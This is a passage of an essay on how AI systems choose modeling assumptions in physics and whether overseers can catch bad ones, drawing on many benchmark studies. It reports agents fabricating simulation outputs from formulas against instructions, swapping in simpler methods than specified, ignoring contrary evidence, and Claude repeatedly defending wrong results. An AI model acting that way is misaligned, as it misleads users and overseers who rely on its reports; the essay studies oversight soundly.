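A single strength for all particles is a sensible first guess, but it gets harder to defend as evidence against it builds up. GPT-5.5 fitted its law to the data four times in a row, with about the same error each time, but didn't try a different kind of law. At least one Claude run found evidence in its data that the particles differed, then dismissed it. Wiemann and colleagues mention one such run in one place and two in another, and say that the two dismissed the pattern as overfitting (mistaking noise for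 structure).

Similarly, in a world with ten invisible particles, no run proposed that they existed. One Claude run measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles should have produced, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. This habit may be common. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues, which found that AI agents in eight scientific fields ignored evidence in 68 percent of the records.

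An agent can also choose experiments that can't expose its assumption. In another world, the force between two particles reverses direction every two time units. One Claude run started with short measurements, concluded that the force didn't change with time, and then took even shorter ones. The force changes by only about 1 percent in the first tenth of a time unit, so very short experiments can't reveal the mistake. Kelvin's tidal evidence for a rigid Earth had the same weakness. A second run of the same model took longer measurements and found the right law.

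Wiemann and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 sort 50 failed runs by the two models according to where the reasoning went wrong. In 16 runs the agent had the right idea but the wrong code. In 15 it saw the relevant data but drew the wrong conclusion, in 10 it ran into a contradiction and didn't act on it, and in 8 it never considered the right kind of law. These numbers are rough, since Claude was sorting some of its own runs and had to pick one cause for each. Still, about two-thirds of the failures happened before the agent wrote its final code, so checking that the code matched the agent's stated law would not have caught them.

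Checking the predictions doesn't always catch a false assumption either. In one world, a force weakens with distance more slowly than an inverse-square law implies. In one run, Qwen3.5 assumed an inverse-square law, and its predictions were accurate enough to pass, but its explanation got only half marks. Someone who followed Friedman and judged the law only by those predictions would have accepted it, and could have been badly wrong at distances the test didn't cover.

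### A simpler method than the user asked for

Agents sometimes replace the method a user has specified with a simpler one. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 published physics papers and asked them to reproduce the numerical results from scratch. The best agent in March 2026, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34 percent. It scored 78 percent for understanding the method but only 21 percent for data accuracy.

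One of the papers calculated the structure of atomic nuclei using a method in which each proton and neutron moves in a field that all the others produce. A program has to recalculate the field and the motion in turn until they agree. One agent instead solved the equation for a single particle in a fixed field. The binding energies and sizes of the nuclei came out reasonably well, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV (million electronvolts), and the tolerance was 0.5 MeV. Removing a proton or neutron from a typical nucleus takes roughly 8 MeV.

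As with the damped spring, one simplification worked for some quantities and failed for another. Physicists have used fixed fields for decades, and a fixed field would be defensible for estimating only a rough size. It was a bad choice for the individual energies, which depend sensitively on how the field responds to the particles. It was also an execution error in this task, because the paper specified the full equations.

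Papers usually leave out some details, such as where a calculation should start or when it should stop. Qiu and colleagues found that agents tended to fill these gaps with the most common choice instead of working out what suited the paper. An assumption can also enter a model without anyone choosing it. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes an agent whose code for the density of a fluid used a default setting that made the fluid compressible. The agent never treated this as an assumption, so it couldn't have reported it to a user who asked for a list of assumptions.

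When a simulation crashed or ran too slowly, some agents in PRBench produced the output files from simple formulas, sometimes with the constants typed in, although the instructions prohibited this. In one case, the code for a demanding quantum simulation looked nearly complete, but the figures came from unrelated exponential curves. A simple formula can be a good idealization if the agent says it is using one, but presenting the formula's output as a simulation result is fabrication, which is worse than a bad idealization. Qiu and colleagues note that such fabrication is hard to detect from the final files alone.

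### Problems that come with their assumptions

AI systems do far better when the question supplies the assumptions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, tested 39 models in October on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. The problems range from hard graduate exercises to early research, and each has a single formula as its answer. Twelve models solved more than 95 percent of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75.

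Liu and colleagues say that conceptual errors, which they define as using the wrong physics or method, have become uncommon among the stronger models. Conceptual errors made up 23 percent of failures in the stronger half of the models and 47 percent in the weaker half. The stronger models also failed much less often, so combining these shares with the accuracy scores gives about one conceptual error per 100 problems for the stronger half and about 15 per 100 for the weaker half.

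In the stronger half, calculation errors caused another 22 percent of failures, and replacing the right answer with a familiar textbook result caused 23 percent. The remaining 32 percent were failures to follow instructions, such as not putting the final answer in a box. In one textbook substitution, Kimi K3 derived the quantity the problem asked for but then multiplied it by a constant to match the usual convention, which made the answer wrong.

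An AI system, Claude Opus 5, assigned these labels, and they are no more precise than the ones in FrontierPhysics. One published example of a conceptual error is a model counting each internal line in a diagram once instead of twice, which many physicists would call a slip.

Models also sometimes give correct answers that they didn't derive. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right formula for one problem, but its working implied that the answer was 2, so it had probably remembered the formula. On average, about 7 percent of correct answers didn't follow from the working, although the rate was close to zero for several of the strongest models. These rates are uncertain because the AI judge that produced them agreed with human experts only 73 percent of the time on whether an answer followed from the working.

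The study provides strong evidence that the best models can work out what a set of assumptions implies, even in a difficult field, but much less evidence about whether they can choose the assumptions. Liu and colleagues adapted some of the problems from courses and textbooks. The original wording often left out necessary assumptions, so they added them. They also ran a model on drafts of the problems and fixed any remaining ambiguities.

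One problem, for example, describes a theory with two particles, one of them the Higgs, and asks for the simpler theory that remains after removing the Higgs. The question states that the Higgs is much heavier than the energies of interest, which justifies removing it, so no model had to decide whether to remove the Higgs or check whether doing so was safe at those energies. GPT-5.6 Terra got the problem wrong because it made the square of the Higgs mass twice as large as it should be.

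### Why the results differ so much

GPT-6.1 Sol solved every field theory problem but passed only 33 of its 168 attempts at the open-ended research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 got 99 percent of the field theory problems right but passed 27 percent of its research attempts. These results could mean that the models calculate well but idealize badly.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the research tasks are harder in many other ways. They take longer, they require a literature search and a paper, and an agent fails if it misses one requirement. A low score on an open-ended task doesn't show that the idealizations were bad. In *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), agents designed optical devices and other components, and an independent simulation tested the designs. The best agents passed only 5 of 26 tasks. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design for all 16 open-ended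 tasks but met the performance targets in just two. An agent can miss a target on these tasks because it ran out of time to improve its design, without having made any bad assumption about the physics.

A more direct test would give a model the same problem twice, once with the assumptions stated and once without. Any drop in performance without them would show how much trouble the model has supplying them. The original textbook problems in the field theory study would be a good place to start, but graders would have to accept any defensible assumption, not only the one in the reference solution.

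It would also help to know how people do on the same tasks. You et al. remark that an inexperienced human might have made the same omission in the graphene problem. They checked their grading criteria on the task authors' own papers, which scored 96 percent on average. But those authors had spent about 270 days on each project and had also written the criteria. Nobody gave other physicists ten hours to attempt the tasks.

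These scores will soon be out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, passed 12 of its 168 research attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, passed 33. The experts labeled only GPT-6 Astra's failures, so we can't tell from their tags whether missing intuition became rarer or the newer models improved at something else.

The clearest pattern across the studies is that AI systems tend to use familiar results and methods. The stronger models in the field theory study replaced correct results with textbook ones about as often as they made calculation errors. The agents that reproduced papers filled gaps with the most common choice. All three attempts at a FrontierPhysics task on pulsars used a standard threshold with no check that it suited the case. These are not necessarily idealizations, but the same habit would lead a system to use Stokes's law for a steel ball. If the habit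 does extend to idealizations, the risk is greatest in problems that look like a textbook case but differ in one important respect.

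## Whether bad idealizations are harder to detect

AI systems tend to rely on familiar textbook assumptions, but an overseer who knows this may still miss the bad ones. James Reason thought that faulty plans are harder to notice than faulty execution, and the same could be true of bad idealizations compared with algebra mistakes. If so, in a fair test, reviewers with equal time and expertise would catch a smaller share of bad idealizations than of algebra mistakes that do equal damage to the answer. To catch a bad idealization, a reviewer has to identify it and explain why it is unacceptable for the model's purpose, so objecting to every assumption doesn't count.

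### Reasons for and against

A reviewer can look for algebra mistakes almost mechanically by rederiving the formula, checking the units, or running the code on a case with a known solution. These checks test whether the math and code are correct (verification), not whether the model represents the real system well enough (validation), so a bad idealization can pass all of them. It can also pass an agent's circular checks of its own work.

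Algebra mistakes also tend to show up in the result. If Kelvin had forgotten to square the temperature gradient, his answer would not have been in units of time. His assumption that the Earth's interior was rigid gave an age in years that many physicists found believable, and they had to know something about rock to doubt it.

On the other hand, a stated assumption is easy to find. A modeler usually says in one line near the start that a fluid has no viscosity, while a wrong sign could be anywhere in twenty pages of algebra. Some algebra mistakes also give plausible answers. Using the diameter instead of the radius in Stokes' law gives a sinking speed for a fine grain of quartz of about 9 millimeters per second instead of 2.2, and few readers would find 9 suspicious. The bad idealization in the steel ball example is much easier to notice, because nobody who has dropped a ball into water would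 believe 370 meters per second.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Any checks OpenAI made before the release had missed the error.

A bad idealization is probably much harder to detect when the modeler hasn't written it down. Several of Kelvin's early readers questioned his stated claim that the Earth was solid, but hardly anyone before Perry questioned his unstated assumption that a solid can't flow.

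### A novice builds a graphene simulation

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how errors survived in one AI-built model. The lead researcher had studied electrical engineering and could program a little, but had taken no courses in fluid flow or heat transfer. With help from AI, the researcher simulated a furnace that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Argon, hydrogen and a little methane flow at low pressure through a tube 60 cm long, past a piece of copper foil at 1,000 °C. The methane breaks up on the copper and leaves carbon there, and the hydrogen removes some of it.

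Two assistants, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the input files for an open-source simulator called MOOSE. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation in one prompt, every attempt failed to converge on a solution. The researcher then built the model in six stages, starting with the temperature and ending with the chemistry on the copper. The result of each stage had to pass a numerical test fixed in advance. The researcher went through the stages twice with each assistant, once without literature and once with four instructions based on published work, such as which form of the methane equation to use.

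The first serious error, which both assistants made without the published instructions, was to leave density out of the equation for methane. The gas enters at 300 K and heats up to 1,273 K, so its density falls to about a quarter of its initial value and it speeds up about fourfold. Let ρ be the density, u the speed and Y the methane's share of the gas by mass. In a steady flow along a simple tube, the same mass of gas passes every point each second, so ρu is constant. If nothing consumes the methane, ρuY is also constant, so Y stays the same along the tube. Ignoring diffusion, the assistants' equation instead keeps uY constant, so Y falls as the gas speeds up, even though no methane has disappeared.

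The equation without ρ is correct for a gas of constant density, so the assistants had in effect assumed constant density even though it varied fourfold. GPT had already made a similar choice at the stage that combined heat and flow, when it used the simplification that works for convection in the mantle, where density varies by only a few percent.

The methane error looked like a real reaction because the simulation showed a dip in methane around the copper, where a reaction would use it up. The dip was less than 1 percent, but an attempt to suppress it effectively removed the flow from the methane equation. This left methane to spread mainly by diffusion and produced the study's headline figure, a false loss of 73 percent. Chiang and He say that neither error was recognizable by eye.

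A simple test exposed both of them. With the reactions switched off, nothing consumes methane, so its share should be the same everywhere and any loss must come from the equations. The researcher had made this a requirement before starting. Once the equation was right, the difference between inlet and outlet fell below 0.01 percent. Thinking of this test takes a little knowledge of the furnace, but much less than judging from a picture whether the methane loss is realistic.

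The assistants also defended wrong results, most persistently when Claude modeled how fast graphene covers the copper. Growth should slow as the bare copper runs out, so the growth rate needs a factor of 1 − θ, where θ is the fraction already covered. Claude discussed this effect repeatedly but left the factor out of its first version. The second version used a fixed value for methane instead of the local one, and treated carbon's molar mass as 12 kilograms instead of 12 grams. The third inverted a density formula, and its simulated graphene covered 98.5 percent of the copper in half a second. Chiang and He estimate this was about 200 times too fast. The error may have been larger, since the rates they list imply that covering the copper takes roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

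Claude defended all three versions using the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the gas moves. When the researcher questioned the half-second result, Claude repeated the argument, then elaborated on it, and then reached the same conclusion in a different way. The simulation converged, and its mass balance was almost perfect. The researcher found the errors by auditing the equations and code by hand. Chiang and He later proposed a quick check that would have revealed the problem: divide the number of sites on the copper by the growth rate to estimate how long covering them should take.

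Most of these were execution errors. Claude left out a factor, which contradicted its own account of the growth, and the unit mistake and the inverted formula were plain slips. The episode shows that an AI system can defend an execution error as fluently as a bad idealization.

Another execution error lasted for 13 prompts. GPT set the inlet gas speed to 14.6 meters per second, but the flow rate, pressure, temperature and width of the tube give 3.45. The same calculation at the furnace's temperature gives 14.6, so GPT had probably used the wrong temperature. The test for that stage missed the mistake because it only checked the ratio of the speed in the middle of the tube to the inlet speed, which is the same for any inlet speed. The ratio the test required, 2, may also have been wrong. It is right for a round tube, but Chiang and He describe their simulations as flat and two-dimensional,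 and for those the ratio is 1.5.

The published instructions reduced the number of prompts in the last stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude, but both assistants still defended some wrong results. These results come from one researcher's experience with one furnace, and the same researcher classified the failures. The study also can't be used to estimate detection rates, because Chiang and He counted a failure only when a person had to correct something, which leaves out any error that nobody noticed.

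### People checking their own work

Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, measured how often people catch errors while solving statistics problems. They had ten people think aloud as they worked and told ten to check each step after finishing it. Participants caught 25 of 56 errors while solving the problems, most often because a calculation gave an extreme value. Instructions to check eliminated nine errors, but people tended to follow them in a routine way.

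About half of the errors that people caught were computational. Computational errors may also have been about half of all the errors, so the first figure doesn't show that they are easier to catch.

Carl Martin Allwood's 1984 follow-up study separates the types of error. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, reports that the study's 16 participants caught 69 percent of their errors overall, including 87 percent of their execution errors but only 52 percent of their errors in choosing a solution method.

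| How people caught the error | Execution errors | Solution-method errors |
|---|---|---|
| They suddenly noticed it | 64% | 23% |
| A result looked strange | 22% | 26% |
| They made a routine check | 2% | 5% |

The whole gap comes from the first row. People often noticed a slip without looking for it, presumably because it didn't match what they meant to write. Someone who chose the wrong method had no such mismatch to notice. Strange results exposed both kinds of error about equally often, which is evidence against the idea that a bad method usually produces a normal-looking answer.

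This is the best evidence for the claim, but it is indirect. Choosing the wrong statistical method is similar to making a bad idealization, though not the same. Allwood also didn't match the errors in different categories by how much they changed the answer.

A similar experiment gave a less clear result. In 1987 Antonio Rizzo and colleagues had 16 people solve problems using a database, and the participants caught 1,097 of their 1,277 errors. Alexander reports that in one version of the experiment, people missed 16 percent of their slips and lapses and 18 percent of their mistakes in unfamiliar problem-solving. In the other version, they missed 5 percent of the slips and lapses and 32 percent of the mistakes.

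An overseer, however, is checking someone else's work. Most of the research reviewed in *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) suggests that people notice their own slips more easily than their mistakes, which often take an outsider to discover. But in a 1997 study by Doireau and colleagues, observers caught other people's mistakes more easily than their slips.

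The reason may be that only the person acting knows what they intended. An observer who sees someone press a button can't tell whether they meant to press a different one, but can see that the plan is bad. An outsider also has no attachment to the plan. If this carries over to scientific models, a fresh reviewer may be better than the modeler at spotting bad idealizations. Bad idealizations would probably be only a little easier for the reviewer to spot than slips, though, because a derivation shows each intended step, so the reviewer can see that a sign changed for no reason.

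### AI systems looking for errors in papers

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested AI systems as outside reviewers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues) introduced one of them, SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors on average in a single attempt. Only 6.1 percent of the errors it reported matched a known one, so it made about 15 false or unconfirmed reports for every error it found.

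o3 found 62.6 percent of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs at least once in four attempts, but none of its duplicated images. SPOT has no category for bad modeling assumptions. The closest errors are probably inappropriate statistical tests, which belong to a category with four errors, and problems with experimental setup, a category with two.

This gap probably comes partly from how Son and colleagues chose the errors. They kept only those that a paper's own authors had admitted, to avoid questions that scientists still dispute. That is a sensible way to get a reliable answer key, but authors are more likely to admit a wrong sign than a bad assumption, which they can defend for years, so a benchmark of admitted errors will tend to leave out the idealizations that are hardest to judge.

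In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI systems insert errors into machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, which produced 713 pairs of papers and errors. GPT-5 did best at finding the errors, listing the inserted one among its top three candidates 19.2 percent of the time and among its top ten 39.1 percent. Xi and colleagues deliberately didn't limit the errors to fixed types, so the overall score combines bad assumptions with other errors.

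Much stronger models have come out since both studies, and they would probably find more errors of every type. That wouldn't necessarily close a gap between types, and the gap could even have grown, because models have improved greatly at mathematics.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

When the answer is right, a reviewer has little reason to question the assumptions behind it. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this in 28 runs of AI coding agents. The agents had a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish electrons from muons, which are similar but heavier. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. Muons produce a sharp early burst, so this share averages about 37 percent for muons passing 10 meters from the detector, compared with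 17 percent for electrons.

In five runs, Claude Opus 4.6 had no hint about what to measure. In three of them, it calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's own duration. At 10 meters, that share was 92 percent for electrons and 69 percent for muons. The measure separated the particles well, but the model wrongly concluded that electrons produce the sharper burst, when muons do.

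The measure misled them because an electron event typically registers about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so it is more likely to include a few very late ones. Suppose almost all the photons in an event arrive within 10 nanoseconds and one arrives at 100. The first quarter of the event then lasts 25 nanoseconds and includes almost every photon, even if they started arriving gradually. At 25 meters, both kinds of event register only about four photons, and the share arriving in the first quarter was the same for both.

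The agents' arithmetic was correct, but they wrongly assumed, without saying so, that the first quarter of an event shows how sharp the initial burst is. Someone who graded only the separation at 10 meters would have passed all three.

Eulig found seven cases of a correct result with a wrong explanation, four in 20 runs of Claude and three in eight runs of two Gemini models. Two checks together flagged all seven. In four cases, Eulig used the agent's explanation to predict the result at a distance the agent hadn't used to support it, and data already in the agent's own tables contradicted the prediction. In the other three, Eulig calculated a better measure from the same data. But Eulig designed these checks after identifying the cases, so seven out of seven isn't a detection rate. The second check also works only if somebody already knows a better measure.

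Another part of the experiment counts against the claim that bad assumptions are hard to catch. Five agents received background notes that contained the false statement that electrons have the larger share of early photons. All five tested the statement against their data and rejected it. One then chose a different measure and defended it with claims that its own tables contradicted. The sample is very small, but the result fits the idea that a false assumption is easier to catch when someone else has written it down.

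### Noticing a problem and ignoring it

Evidence against an assumption doesn't help if the reviewer ignores it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents on scientific tasks more than 25,000 times. An AI system then labeled each step of the agents' reasoning in a sample of the records (619, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). In 68 percent of the sampled records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53 percent it made a claim it never tested, and in only 26 percent it changed its position because of contrary evidence.

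The agents may have done better than these figures suggest. A record counted toward the 68 percent if it had even one unused result. Unused results were most common in routine tasks, at 82 percent, although the agents did well on many of those tasks. In some records the agent may never have encountered contrary evidence. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and newer models have long since overtaken all three.

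Newer evidence suggests the problem persists. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) changed the data behind a set of biology questions so that the data no longer supported the official answers. Claude agents still earned 77 percent of the available credit when the evidence was missing. They often noticed it was missing but gave the same answer anyway, and they often kept that answer even when the evidence was reversed.

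The models can probably weigh evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models can calculate exactly how far new data should shift a probability, at least when the problem determines the answer. The biology agents failed to apply what they had noticed to a conclusion they already held. An overseer who asks an AI system to review a scientific model should therefore read the individual problems the system mentions, even if its overall verdict is favorable.

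### How to test the claim directly

The evidence supports the claim best for people checking their own work, because Allwood's participants missed far more bad methods than slips. The claim is unproven for outside reviewers, and the study by Doireau and colleagues is evidence against it. It seems very likely to be true of unstated assumptions, since a reviewer has to think of the assumption before objecting to it. But the evidence for that comes from individual cases, such as Kelvin's rigid Earth and the constant density in the furnace.

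A direct test would need to compare matched errors, and none of these studies does. For example, a good model of a round quartz grain 0.7 mm across sinking in water includes the water's inertia and predicts a speed of about 11 centimeters per second. One flawed version would use Stokes' law, which ignores that inertia, and get about 45 with correct algebra. The other would start from the good model but get 45 through an algebra mistake. Reviewers of either version would see the same wrong number, so the answer alone couldn't make one error easier to catch than the other.

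The experimenters would need several dozen such sets from different fields, each with a correct version to measure false alarms. Specialists would first have to agree that the idealization in each set is indefensible for the stated purpose. Each reviewer would then get one randomly assigned version from each set, along with the purpose, a tolerance and a fixed amount of time. Reviewers would get credit only if they both located the error and explained it.

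The study should state half of the bad idealizations as written assumptions and leave the other half for the reviewer to discover. If reviewers catch bad idealizations as often as algebra errors when the assumptions are in writing, then making AI systems list their assumptions would solve much of the problem. If they still miss more of the bad idealizations, they also need to know more about the system being modeled. Comparing specialists with mathematicians from other fields would help test this, since the mathematicians should do about as well on the algebra but worse on the idealizations.

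The experiment would need roughly 170 reviews of each kind of error to distinguish a detection rate of 50 percent from one of 35 percent, and more if some models are much harder to review than others. At an hour each, 340 reviews would be expensive with human specialists but cheap with AI reviewers. The experimenters should use both, because an AI reviewer may miss the same assumptions that the AI system missed when it built the model.

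Planted errors may not resemble the ones that AI systems make. A second experiment could use models that AI systems built, with specialists sorting the errors afterwards. This would be more realistic, but the errors would be harder to match, and the experiment would still leave out any bad idealizations that the specialists missed.

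## Procedures for judging an AI's idealizations

Until somebody runs such an experiment, overseers have to rely on procedures whose benefits are only partly known. They can require the AI system to state its assumptions, grade its work against criteria written for the problem, compare the work with expert solutions, or have a second AI system look for flaws in it. Researchers built versions of all of these in 2026, but mostly to improve or grade whole solutions, so the evidence about idealizations is indirect.

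### Writing the assumptions down first

*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for theoretical physics calculations that keeps a written record of its assumptions. One AI model plans the solution, while others run code, search the literature and check the work. They all write to a shared ledger that keeps every entry. Before deriving anything, the planning model has to record how it interprets the problem, which definitions and conventions it will use, and where it claims the result will hold. Each later step lists the earlier entries it depends on.

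A reader can therefore trace the answer back to its assumptions, or pick one assumption and see what would fail without it. When the planning model replaces a step, the old version stays visible. This should make it harder for a modeler to switch justifications unnoticed, as happened in the tax forecast. The record could also include the model's purpose and tolerance, as in Nee and colleagues' validity record, and tests fixed in advance, like the ones that exposed the methane error in the graphene furnace.

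One AI verifier checks individual steps in the ledger. It sees only the step and the entries that step cites, and tries to derive the result another way or test it on special cases. Another verifier reads the whole ledger before the user gets the answer. Its instructions include looking for assumptions that the planning model overlooked or strengthened without noting the change.

The single-step check mostly tests derivations, so it does little to catch a bad idealization. The planning model also selects which steps to send, so an assumption it treats as harmless may never get a separate check. The full review is more likely to catch a bad idealization, but Morgensztern and colleagues concede that nobody can scrutinize an assumption until it is written down, and that the system may not detect that it has made a choice. Kelvin's ledger, for example, would have included the assumption that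 the Earth is solid, but probably not the assumption that the solid can't flow.

An overseer can reduce this risk by asking the system to list, for each equation, what must be true of the target for the equation to hold. The heat equation that Kelvin used holds only if heat moves by conduction alone, and a modeler who had to write that down would be more likely to ask whether the rock moves too.

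Morgensztern and colleagues used their system to prove a theorem and do calculations in string theory. They say it was better than ordinary chat interfaces at not claiming results it didn't have and at finding inconsistencies in their requests. They base this on their experience with the system rather than a measured comparison. Their work was also mostly pure geometry, where an assumption is more often a convention or a mathematical condition than a false statement about a real object.

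Having to give a reason for each assumption might also improve the choice itself. In *ReasModel*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a modeling system that tries this. When the system rejects a standard method, it has to quote the conditions under which the method applies and explain why the problem doesn't meet them. They tested the effect of removing some other parts of the system, but not this one. Allwood and Montgomery found that people told to check each step tended to do so in a routine way, and a required justification could easily become just as routine. For now, the main reason to ask for written reasons is that a reviewer can check them.

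### Criteria written for the problem

Many automated graders use the same general criteria for every model, such as how rigorous or practical it is. *How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic rubric with criteria written separately for each of 97 problems from a Chinese modeling contest for postgraduates. An AI system split each problem into parts and drafted criteria for seven stages of work on each part, including developing assumptions. Experts then revised the drafts.

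To see how well each rubric matched human judgment, they used an *intraclass correlation*. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the reports:

ICC = (variance between reports) / (variance between reports + variance between graders + leftover variance).

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 if the graders agree perfectly and about 0 if their scores are unrelated. The absolute-agreement version requires them to give the same scores, not only the same ranking. Suppose an expert gives three reports 2, 4 and 6 out of 10. If an automated grader gives them 6, 8 and 10, the ranking is identical but the ICC is only 0.33, because each automated score is 4 points higher. If it gives them 7, 8 and 7, the ICC is 0.

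The intraclass correlation with the experts' scores was 0.012 for the generic rubric and 0.673 for the problem-specific criteria. The generic scores were mostly between 6.5 and 8.5, much like the 7, 8 and 7 in the example. One report on radar target tracking scored at least 8.5 on all four generic criteria, although its code didn't run.

However, the experts, three students who had won medals in modeling contests, used the same problem-specific criteria as the automated grader, which probably explains some of the gap between 0.012 and 0.673. The higher figure shows that people and the AI grader apply a given checklist in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the checklist is good.

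The checklist seems especially weak on idealizations. For the radar problem, one criterion is that the report states its assumptions about measurement noise and independence and acknowledges their limits. A system could satisfy this by writing that it assumes the radars' errors are independent and that this may not always hold. It would get credit even if all the radars shared a faulty clock. A better criterion would require the report to show that correlated errors would move the predicted position by less than the tolerance.

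The study's AI systems scored roughly 4 to 6 out of 10 on the core stages, which include assumptions, and 2 to 3 on writing code and checking results. When an AI system sorted the graders' complaints about weak assumption sections, the most common was that nobody had checked the assumptions. Complaints about unrealistic assumptions were rare, at about 1 percent or less. That may be because the assumptions were realistic, or because the graders mainly looked for whether a report stated and justified its assumptions. Liu and colleagues also counted hidden idealizations, but they reported them in 38 to 46 percent of the weak sections in their table and 11 to 17 percent in their text. The systems were 2025 models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and o4-mini, so current ones would probably score higher.

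Specific criteria can also be too strict. In one contest problem, an AI system replaced the required statistical procedures with other reasonable ones, and its score for assumptions fell to 1.5 on one part. The low score was fair because the problem had specified the procedures and the system didn't justify the change. But a rubric that required a method only because its author preferred it would penalize defensible alternatives.

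Ren and colleagues try to avoid this in their benchmark, MathModeling-Bench, which has 46 problems and 282 weighted requirements. They started from the contest organizers' marking guides, and they don't penalize a report for leaving out one accepted method if it carries out another correctly. A report also has to show how its results follow from its inputs and assumptions. On these requirements, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55 out of 100 by itself and 75 inside their modeling system.

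Such a rubric can still give credit only for alternatives that its writers recognize. An overseer with a new problem also has no marking guide and needs to know the subject well enough to write one. It's best to write it before reading the AI's report, since a fluent defense of the assumptions can influence what the overseer thinks to ask for.

### Comparison with expert solutions

Comparing an AI's answer with a trustworthy answer from someone else can reveal a bad assumption that no one thought to check. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol used the rule that the fragments' center of mass continues along the original path. The rule is correct, but it applies to the fragments' positions at a single moment, and the fragments can land at different times.

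Suppose a shell is 20 meters up and moving horizontally at 10 meters per second when it bursts into two equal halves. One half is thrown upward at 10 meters per second and the other downward at the same speed. The center-of-mass rule puts their average landing point 20.2 meters horizontally from the burst. The halves actually land at 12.4 and 32.8 meters, which average 22.6. A reviewer with the right answer would see at once that 20.2 was wrong, even without noticing the unstated assumption that the halves land together.

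But reference answers are often wrong. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by AI models on six physics benchmarks.

| Source of the apparent error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
| AI model was wrong | 19 | 6% |

Most of the grading mistakes came from two benchmarks that compare formulas by fixed rules. One grading program marked a rope tension of P/(3√6) wrong because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The faulty questions are more relevant to idealization because some left out an assumption needed to get the intended answer. For instance, a question about the energy of a magnetic model didn't say which of two standard conventions to use. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four, so an AI system could make a defensible choice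 and still be marked wrong. After the physicists removed faulty questions and regraded the rest, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47 to 79 percent.

Ansari and colleagues mostly examined answers that graders had rejected, so their figures don't show how often graders accept wrong answers, or right answers that rest on bad assumptions. An overseer has more reason to worry about these acceptances.

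A judge who uses many expert solutions depends less on any one of them. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 problems from two student modeling contests and the answers from 94 prizewinning papers. An AI system's score on a problem is how close its answers are, on average, to the papers' answers. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent overall. It scored 83 percent on the Chinese contest but 46 percent on the American one, whose problems are more open-ended.

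Two of the problems show what a panel of experts can and can't do. In one, a dragon made of linked benches moves around a turn, and the modeler has to find the highest speed its head can travel without any part exceeding 2 meters per second. Twelve AI models found the same value and lost points because it differed from the value in the prizewinning paper that Wu and colleagues were using as their reference. When they checked, they found that the paper's speed broke the limit and the models were right.

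The other problem was whether momentum is real in tennis. Ten of 11 prizewinning teams concluded that it is, but the team behind the original reference answer concluded that it isn't. A system that agrees with the majority scores 0.91 and one that agrees with the minority scores 0.09. Wu and colleagues think the difference in scores depends on which valid statistical test a system chose, so they leave this problem out of their headline rankings.

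The models' agreement on the dragon's speed was good evidence because the speed follows from geometry. Agreement on an open question is weaker evidence, since ten teams may agree because they learned the same method, and many AI analysts can share a habit. A panel of physicists in 1890, for example, would have supported Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, which was far too low.

Wu and colleagues also compare only the final numbers, so a system can score well despite a bad idealization if it happens not to affect the result, or score badly because it used different units. On one problem, some teams reported an index of about 1,080 for a fish population, while AI systems gave the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing the lists of assumptions would be more useful for judging idealizations. If every expert included a factor that the AI system left out, the overseer should ask why.

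When there is no expert solution, an overseer can at least check whether the answer respects known limits. Wu and colleagues' program gives no credit for answers that break a stated constraint, such as a solar plant with too little power. But it checks only the power that the system reports, which may depend on the idealization in question, and not whether a real plant would produce that much.

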